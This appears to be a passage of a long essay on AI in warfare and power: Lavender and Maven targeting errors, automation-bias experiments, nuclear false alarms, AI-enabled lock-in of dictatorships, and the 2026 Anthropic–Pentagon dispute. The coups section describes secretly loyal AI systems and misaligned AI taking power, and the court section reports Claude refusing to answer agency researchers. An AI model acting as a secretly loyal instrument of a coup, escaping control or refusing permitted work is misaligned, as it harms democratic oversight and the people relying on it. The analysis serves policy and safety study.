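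At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Some of those wrongly listed were men who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one, so checking that the target was male would not have caught these errors. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also found no sign that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

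The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Conversation. The denials about AI and Lavender contradict the officers, but the rule on independent examination could exist alongside twenty-second checks if officers ignored it or the army let them ignore it.

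Some evidence for the officers' account comes from other sources. Abraham obtained footage of a lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described software that finds dangerous people by their resemblance to known ones. The unit's commander, a general, had also written a book under a pen name that called people a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. Gwern makes the same argument about slow human approval. Given the lecture and the book, it seems likely that the army had such a tool, but they don't show how carefully officers used it after October 2023.

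If the officers are right, automation bias explains only part of what happened, because their superiors had told them they needn't look any further before accepting a name. Training officers not to trust the computer too much would not make them look further if they were following that policy.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon's Maven project has supplied AI for choosing targets since 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes an early case from Syria in 2019. During the raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor says that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. The AI's contribution is clear in this case because human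 observers had missed the vehicle.

Maven's part in a much deadlier mistake is harder to establish. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Published death tolls range from 156 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The software company Palantir runs the current version of Maven, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and suggests targets and weapons. Maven also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for striking them, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). With Maven's help, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

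*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry by late November. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images showed a wall between the school and the base by 2017, and later a soccer pitch. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven therefore received the old classification and recommended the site as a target for the first day.

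Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Some personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it was not responsible for finding such problems and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Staff responsible for protecting civilians might have caught the error, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their team at the regional command from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the site.

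Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues almost the opposite about AI. His sources blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. A closer look at the satellite images, or just an internet search, could have revealed the school, and software is good at both. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught anomalies.

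Both accounts can be true. People made the original error, and Maven helped them act on it before anyone looked again. The naval base next door was a priority, so a shorter list made by hand would probably have included it too. But a slower process would have given people more chances to notice the soccer pitch. Still, more time might not have been enough. Sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

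Maven's overall error rate in Iran is unknown. Military Times cites older Pentagon data showing that Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures do little to explain the Minab strike, because the missiles hit the building they were aimed at.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. Sankar has a commercial interest in this claim, which implies a more than thousandfold reduction in labor per target. Even a much smaller reduction would be a problem if the number of people checking the results stayed the same, and a bigger one if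 that number fell by 90%.

### How readily people defer

Laboratory experiments can isolate deference to a machine from the effects of orders and bad records. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants act as drone operators. Participants saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's assessment. They could keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

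The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people still reversed their answer more than half the time in one experiment and about two-thirds of the time in another. If someone's first answers are right 70% of the time, the robot disagrees with half of them, and the person gives way in two-thirds of those cases, the robot's advice lowers their accuracy from 70% to about 57%.

An older experiment shows that people can defer to a computer by missing what it fails to flag, as well as by following its bad advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention, and they knew it could be wrong. When the aid failed to prompt them, they missed about 41% of events, compared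 with 3% for students who had no aid. When it told them to do something the instruments contradicted, they did it about 65% of the time.

The staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence seem to have made the first of these mistakes, taking the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong.

None of these participants was making a real life-and-death decision, and trained officers may be more careful. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on its advice, using a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task set in a security context and could revise their answers after advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which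 levelled off among those who knew the most. This gives some reason for hope about specialists, but less about an army that has just given a new system to thousands of people.

People can also make terrible mistakes by disregarding a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members, under pressure and expecting an attack, reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. So a rule of always trusting human judgement over the computer's wouldn't be safe either.

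### Three false alarms

Millions of people could die if officials believed a machine's false warning of a nuclear attack. In three Cold War incidents, ordinary computers and sensors produced false warnings without any AI.

On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert within minutes.

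On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than a dollar caused American displays to show constantly changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no attack, and officers concluded that the displays were wrong.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated one American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no quick way to check the warnings. He reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system, so he reported the warnings as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered them.

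Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on, so we can't be certain that he prevented a war. But in each case someone had reason to doubt the warning. The Americans had a second source of information, and Petrov knew what an attack should look like.

### What AI would change

AI could make such alarms rarer. Software could learn to recognise sunlight on clouds, or notice that missile counts were changing in a way no real attack would produce. It could also compare many sensors within seconds, which would leave people more of the short time available to think. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. Detection, checks and briefing take up part of that time before a president can decide anything.

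But no country has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a model on. Developers would have to use test launches and simulations, and the model could fail, as the Soviet satellites did, in a situation nobody thought to simulate. An enemy or a hacker might also find inputs that make it give the wrong answer.

In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the missile warnings with separate evidence. If one AI system merges all the evidence into a single assessment, the officer may see only "attack, 97% likely" and have nothing to compare it with. Maven also merges many sources, and at Minab the merged picture included the wrong classification but not the analyst's note.

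Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any day is one in a million, and a system detects every attack but raises a false alarm one day in 10,000. In a million days, it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. If AI cut false alarms by 90%, there would still be ten for each real attack, and an alarm would be false about 91% of the time.

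The improvement could also change how people respond. The old system gives a false alarm about once in 27 years, so the staff remember the last one. The new system gives one about once in 270 years, so nobody on duty has ever seen it wrong. If officers and leaders would have acted on one false alarm in twenty from the old system but would act on one in two from the new one, the chance of a mistaken launch stays exactly the same:

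- Old system: 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 200,000 per day
- New system: 1/100,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 200,000 per day

These numbers are invented, and trust might rise much less with good training, but they show why a more accurate system is not automatically safer.

AI could leave leaders less time to decide even if it speeds up the analysis. If a government gets its assessment two minutes sooner, it can use the extra time to think, or its generals can plan on getting a decision two minutes sooner. A government that believes its rival's machines will react faster may feel that it cannot wait.

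### Promises of human control

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of and involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement, and neither is a treaty or provides for inspections.

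The American and Chinese statement is also narrow. A president who orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported an attack is still in control of the decision. The 2022 statement is broader because the word "informing" covers the warning a leader receives. But it sets no minimum for how much a human has to do. By the officers' account, a human was involved in approving every name on Lavender's list but spent about 20 seconds on each.

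### The prediction or the missiles?

A wrong prediction could therefore start a nuclear war without an AI agent. Suppose the warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. Officers who have never known it to be wrong pass the report on, and a leader launches missiles in the few minutes before the supposed attack would land. The other side then retaliates. The AI has no goal and takes no action, and everyone involved may be trying to defend their country.

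One objection is that the weapons and the doctrine are the real cause, since a prediction can't destroy a city and a false alarm matters much less to a government that would never launch on warning alone. The objection seems right about the remedy. Giving up the option to launch on warning would protect against every kind of false alarm, including those from cheap chips, while banning AI in early warning would leave the older faults in place.

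A false missile warning could do nothing without weapons, but that doesn't show that AI must be an agent to cause a catastrophe. If the missiles and the doctrine stay the same and the prediction is correct, there is no war that day, so the prediction makes the difference. We would say the same of a spy whose false report started a war between two armed states.

The objection is stronger if we compare AI with the warning systems it would replace. Those also produced false alarms, so AI might prevent more wars than it causes. Nobody has good evidence either way, partly because governments keep these systems secret. But a tool that lowers the overall risk could still cause a catastrophe, so the comparison doesn't show that catastrophe requires an agent. The scenario requires only a sensor error, an officer who trusts the warning and a short deadline, and each of these has already occurred separately.

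A large nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one. In *The precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about one in a thousand, because even a severe nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

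## Could a dictatorship equipped with AI last for ever?

Survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, and a later Chinese government could close the camps in Xinjiang. In a durable dystopia, no such recovery would ever be possible, because nobody could remove the rulers. AI tools might seem enough to keep such rulers in power, since the rulers could choose the goal and make the plan themselves.

Dictators have tried to make their rule permanent, and none has succeeded. Knowing why their regimes fell helps us judge whether AI tools could change that.

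### Why dictatorships end

The economist Bryan Caplan discussed the worst of these governments in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In his account, totalitarian rulers want to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. Few people want to change that much, so the rulers threaten them and carry out the threats on a massive scale. Governments of this kind killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan thinks only a small fraction of this brutality was necessary to keep the rulers in power, so a regime that mainly wanted to survive could be much less violent than Stalin's.

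The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Communist Party ruled Russia for 74. The Kim family has governed North Korea since 1948. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of such regimes to rivals abroad, resistance at home and the problem of succession.

Resistance at home can come from the public or from the ruler's own generals. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32.

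Succession can change a regime without ending it. Caplan notes in *What the Future* (Econlib, 2005), a post about his chapter, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao. A prediction tool could help a ruler choose his heir by searching the candidates' messages and contacts for signs of disloyalty. But the heir might later change his mind, and once in full control he would have less reason to hide it. A language model could answer questions in the founder's voice for centuries, but his successors could ignore the answers.

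Some rulers have tried to extend their lives, which would delay the need for an heir. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-sung funded longevity research and had blood transfusions from young Koreans, while Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. An AI program that designs drugs might eventually do better, and it would be strictly a tool, not an agent.

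Surveillance tools are more obviously useful against revolt, because they can find organisers before a crowd forms. The "AI-tocracy" research suggests that facial recognition has already reduced unrest in China. Propaganda tools can keep angry people from learning how many others are angry.

East Germany had extensive surveillance without AI. Its secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people and ran well over 100,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, and the police and soldiers waiting for them did not shoot. Better information about the marchers would not have helped the government, because its forces were unwilling to fire.

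The same problem arises with insiders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and soldiers shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu on Christmas Day. A loyalty score might have identified the wavering generals in advance, but somebody would still have had to arrest them. Whoever controls both the score and the arrests is also well placed to overthrow the ruler.

Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Freer neighbours also threaten a dictatorship in peacetime, because its people can compare their lives with those across the border. AI tools can help a regime hide what life is like abroad, choose targets and design weapons. But its neighbours can build the same tools, so a regime that relies on them has to get ahead of its neighbours and stay ahead.

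Totalitarian rulers make people afraid to report bad news, which Caplan considers part of the reason why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI forecasting tool could also give a dictator warnings that officials would be afraid to give. This may be an underrated benefit, although the tool would depend on data from those officials, who might distort it to protect their careers.

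### What permanence demands

A regime can become much safer and still have almost no chance of lasting for ever. If it has the same chance p of falling each year, its chance of surviving T years is:

P(survival) = (1 − p)^T

| Yearly chance of falling | Survival odds fall to a half after | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 34 years | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 37% |
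| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 90% |
| 0.0001% | about 690,000 years | 99.9% |

Even a dictatorship that cut its yearly risk of falling from 2% to 0.1% would probably fall within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. A lasting dystopia would therefore require much more than better policing, because the risk would have to be very close to zero.

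To last for ever, a dictatorship would also have to deal with every cause of collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 1% chance each year of falling to a revolt, and that a new ruler takes over every 25 years, with a 30% chance each time that the succession ends the system. Its chance of lasting a century is about 9%. If surveillance tools eliminated revolts, this would rise only to 24%, because the regime would still have to survive four successions. Over five centuries it would have to survive twenty, and its chance of doing so would be less than 0.1%.

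A dictatorship whose ruler never aged would face fewer successions, but the ruler could still die from an accident, an infection or a bullet. At a yearly risk of death of 0.1%, roughly that of an American in their twenties, the ruler would have even odds of living another 690 years, which would be horrifying for the ruler's subjects but not permanent.

The formula can also understate a regime's chance of lasting, because it assumes that we know p, and for a new kind of regime we don't. Suppose historians are 99% sure that such a regime would face the usual 2% risk of falling each year, but allow a 1% chance that it would face none at all. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the case they consider unlikely. The fall of many past dictatorships is therefore only limited comfort if AI could remove the reasons they fell.

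### The lock-in argument

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do exactly that. Their argument is about whether lock-in would be technically feasible, and it has four main steps:

1. **Record the values.** A written constitution needs interpreters, who may twist it or misunderstand it. A digital mind could hold a much more detailed version of the founders' values and apply it to cases they never imagined. It might be an AI trained for the purpose, or a simulation of a founder's own brain if that becomes possible.
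2. **Preserve the record.** Computers can keep many copies, compare them and repair any that have changed.
3. **Put AI systems in charge of carrying it out.** They could staff the government, the economy and the armed forces. They would not age, and their operators could restore them from an earlier copy if their goals began to drift.
4. **Protect the institution.** If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, no outsider could easily bring it down. Backups in many places would protect it from natural disasters.

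Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The second step works because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, and at the end of the year a program compares the copies and keeps the majority version. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. With five, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.001%, and more copies reduce it further. No dictator has been able to do anything like this with his heirs, because nobody can compare an heir's values with the founder's and correct the differences.

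Error correction protects only the stored data, so if the developers misunderstood the founder, or every copy contains the same flaw, the program will preserve the mistake. The third step also assumes that developers can reliably give AGI the goals they choose. Carlsmith thinks they may fail to do this, in which case a dictator might give control of the country to machines with different goals.

The fourth step is the hardest to reach. It covers how an institution could stay dominant once most of the world's power supports it, but not how a dictator would persuade or force the world to give that support. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2012, later named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own case that this century could determine the long-term future. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

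Still, the argument provides a way for the owner's victory to outlast her, which the paperclip variation lacked. Machines that kept pursuing her goals would not need successors and would not be free to give power back.

Those machines would be agents, however obedient. Tools could handle the first two steps by storing the founder's values and even explaining what they imply for a new case. But someone then has to act on the answer, and in the third step the AI does so for as long as the regime lasts, including in situations nobody planned for.

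The definition of lock-in affects this conclusion. *What is lock-in* collects several definitions, including one that counts a feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time, whatever keeps it in place. Jess Riedel, who co-wrote the lock-in paper, instead describes a world with a single AGI decision-maker at the top whose values never change. His definition requires an agent, so the broader one is fairer for testing whether tools would be enough.

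### A coup without accomplices

Before a dictatorship can last, someone has to seize power, which has always taken a lot of people. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would make this easier.

The first is open loyalty to one person. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the president. The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could build military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. The third is exclusive access. A few officials could keep to themselves the best systems for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and build up power until nobody could stop them.

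Replacing people with AI systems can make a coup plot much less likely to be exposed. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI systems do the work of 90 of them, the chance that the remaining ten all go along is about 60%.

The AI systems might refuse too, but they would decide less independently than ninety officers, each with their own conscience. Ninety copies of one model have the same training, so if one obeys an illegal order, the others probably will as well. This could help a democracy if the developer had trained the model to refuse to take part in coups, since every copy would have that training. It would help the plotter more if the plotter controlled the training. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits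 for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers.

A reader commenting on a forum version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a human who attempts such a coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take power. The plotter has to trust the AI systems and can't easily use people to keep them in check. A dictator who replaces his generals with AI because they might betray him may face a danger he understands much less.

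The first two methods require agents, because a loyal robot regiment has to choose and carry out actions during a crisis. Exclusive access could begin with tools. A program that only finds weaknesses in a rival's computers or designs a better weapon might give a small group an enormous lead. But without agents, the group needs people to use the program's results, and it still needs them after it has won.

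### Can tools do without obedient agents?

The strongest argument that AI tools alone could make a dictatorship permanent starts from the idea that a ruler may need very few supporters. If recognition software watches the cameras and a language model reads the letters, a secret police of 90,000 might shrink to a few thousand. The ruler could pay them extremely well and watch them more closely than anyone else.

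People's fear of one another could then account for much of their obedience. A guard might hate the regime but obey because he expects the other guards to obey, and they may be obeying for the same reason. Surveillance keeps them from finding this out, since nobody can safely ask. In principle, people could keep such a regime running for a very long time without any of them wanting it.

Tools might also change what people want. Ord's dystopias include worlds that most inhabitants support because they believe in a mistaken ideology, and AI propaganda from childhood onwards could make such support more likely. Caplan worried about genetic screening. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Cheap, accurate screening for personality would lead him to lower this to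 3% if parents stayed free to choose, but raise it to 10% under extensive government regulation. A program that ranks embryos by predicted obedience only returns a score, but a government that enforced its rankings for generations might eventually have subjects, soldiers and heirs who were less inclined to rebel.

These possibilities are disturbing, but the regime would still depend on people to act for it. A smaller secret police can still split. Guards who obey only because they expect others to obey may all stop within days once a few get away with refusing, and this has to happen only once in a thousand years to end the regime. Governments have long taught children what to think, without getting their yearly risk of collapse anywhere near one in a million. Screening embryos for obedience would come closest to removing the problem, if the relevant traits are predictable enough, but the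 people who choose the embryos would also have to agree on whom future generations should obey.

An obedient agent removes the need for this continued human cooperation. It can make arrests as well as recommend them, monitor the guards, repair the cameras, and respond when rebels try something new. It pursues the aim its owner set and doesn't need a conflicting goal of its own, so Carlsmith's argument about AI that escapes control doesn't apply to it. But nobody else could stop it, and after a while its owner couldn't either.

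Some automated weapons fall between tools and obedient agents. A gun that fires at anyone who crosses a fence acts without a human, but it has barely more agency than a thermostat. A regime could connect such guns and locks to a scoring program, so that a bad enough score locks a door or triggers a shot. This would replace some soldiers without using anything that plans. But people find ways around fixed defences, and machinery eventually breaks. To last for centuries against intelligent opponents, the system would need either people to adapt it or the ability to adapt itself, which would make it much more of an agent.

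So it seems that AI tools could make repression more severe and longer-lasting, but probably not permanent. This conclusion depends on the assumption that screening and indoctrination could not make human supporters perfectly reliable.

A repressive regime could also contribute to an existential catastrophe without lasting for ever. Caplan points out that totalitarian governments are worse at anticipating disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. If such a government ruled most of the world for 500 years, it might overlook a pandemic or blunder into a war from which humanity never recovered. AI tools would have added to the risk by prolonging the regime, though the pandemic or war would have made the loss permanent.

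### When watching everyone looks necessary

The argument so far assumes that people would overthrow the regime if they could, but they might decide that they need it. If AI tools made it easy to design a virus that could kill billions, any free person might be a mortal danger to everyone else. In such a world, which Bostrom calls vulnerable, even people who love liberty might vote for universal surveillance.

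Partial surveillance would not be enough. Suppose one person in 100 million tries to release such a virus each year, which makes 80 attempts in a world of eight billion people. To keep the yearly chance of disaster near 0.1%, the authorities would have to stop all but about one attempt in 80,000. Because the virus would cross borders, they would have to do this in every country, which would create strong pressure for a world authority.

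This seems to be the strongest argument that tools could bring about a permanent dystopia. The threat of the virus gives each new generation of police and officials its own reason to keep the system going, which fear of the ruler does not. Knowledge of how to make the virus won't disappear, so the emergency never officially ends. A revolt would look like an attempt to kill everyone, and a world government would have no rivals abroad to defeat it or to show its subjects a better life. If a tyrant later took over the authority, the cameras, the files and the habit of obedience would already be there.

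Caplan seems to have thought that the absence of rivals would matter a great deal. He would lower his 5% estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall over the next thousand years, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained. That 250-fold difference is far larger than the effect he gave to genetic screening, though both figures are guesses from before modern AI.

80,000 Hours puts the overall risk lower, at about 0.3% over roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The last number is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. It would have to be higher in a world that had already agreed to a single authority with the power to watch everyone.

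There are good replies to the argument. Bostrom's claim is conditional, and 80,000 Hours says people are wrong to read his paper as a call for a global surveillance state. A weapon that anyone can make and nobody can defend against may never exist. If one did, governments could start by controlling the materials needed to make it, as they can by screening DNA orders, before putting everyone under constant surveillance. Even constant surveillance would not be tyranny if courts and voters controlled what the watchers may look for and could replace them.

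But that last protection depends on people who can still refuse an order or lose an election. An authority that had to stop all but one of 80,000 attempts would find human inspectors slow and unreliable, and would have a respectable reason to let AI agents search homes and make arrests. Citizens who accepted surveillance as protection from a virus could then lose any say over the agents that enforced it.

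## Rules on use and rules on systems: the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the EU AI Act

Whether people keep some control over such machines depends partly on the rules they adopt beforehand. A rule can limit what people do with AI or what AI systems do by themselves. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over one limit of each kind.

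### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. It allowed offensive hacking, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

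In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies have bought phone-location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model can make such data far more revealing by combining it with millions of other records. He said he refused autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be terrible. He accepted foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, in a statement reported in borzou's *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (2026).

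The surveillance limit mostly concerns a system that works as instructed. If an official asks Claude to work out from phone records who attended a protest, and Claude does so correctly, the harm comes from what the official wanted. (Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more than the user intended, which would be a fault in the system.) The weapons limit concerns the removal of human decisions, since even an autonomous weapon that followed its orders perfectly would fire without anyone approving each target.

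As Claude becomes more reliable, Amodei's stated reason for keeping it out of autonomous weapons gets weaker, and tests could help show when it no longer applies. But his reason for refusing mass surveillance gets stronger, because a more capable model can find out more about more people. Even perfectly reliable robot soldiers could make a coup easier, which is another reason to want people in charge of weapons.

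### The Pentagon's case for every lawful use

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". When he met Anthropic on 24 February, he called its concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department.

The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon still fought hard against the limits because its complaint was about who would interpret them. Both "mass surveillance" and "human involvement" leave a lot open to interpretation.

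The Pentagon had some grounds for this complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said that at a December 2025 meeting it expected the military to call Anthropic in real time if the military needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the operation was apparently the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

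Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

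### Two laws and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label allows the Pentagon to keep a company's products out of defence contracts, and officials normally reserve it for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in courts in California and Washington.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She found that openly insisting on contract terms is nothing like sabotage, and that Anthropic had no way to change or switch off a model once the military was running it. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.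 The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's limits less than it might seem to. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) that she did not decide whether a company's decisions about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

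The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as needed. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military will need new versions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found it reasonable to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. They cited an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. Lin had given that incident little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the agency on a solution.

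Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law applied only to deliberate subversion. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's injunction remains in force, but the Pentagon can still use the 2018 law to exclude Anthropic from its contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ.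 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

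### Should a company settle such limits?

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

Another objection, on democratic grounds, is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. People who like Anthropic's limits might feel differently about a supplier that refused to help defend an ally, or one that barred the military only from investigating the supplier's friends.

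This seems right about who should have the final say, but it doesn't follow that a company must sell its product for every lawful purpose. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left military policy to the government. The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives little guidance where legislators have not yet considered what AI makes possible. Congress could answer the democratic objection by defining both limits and writing them into law.

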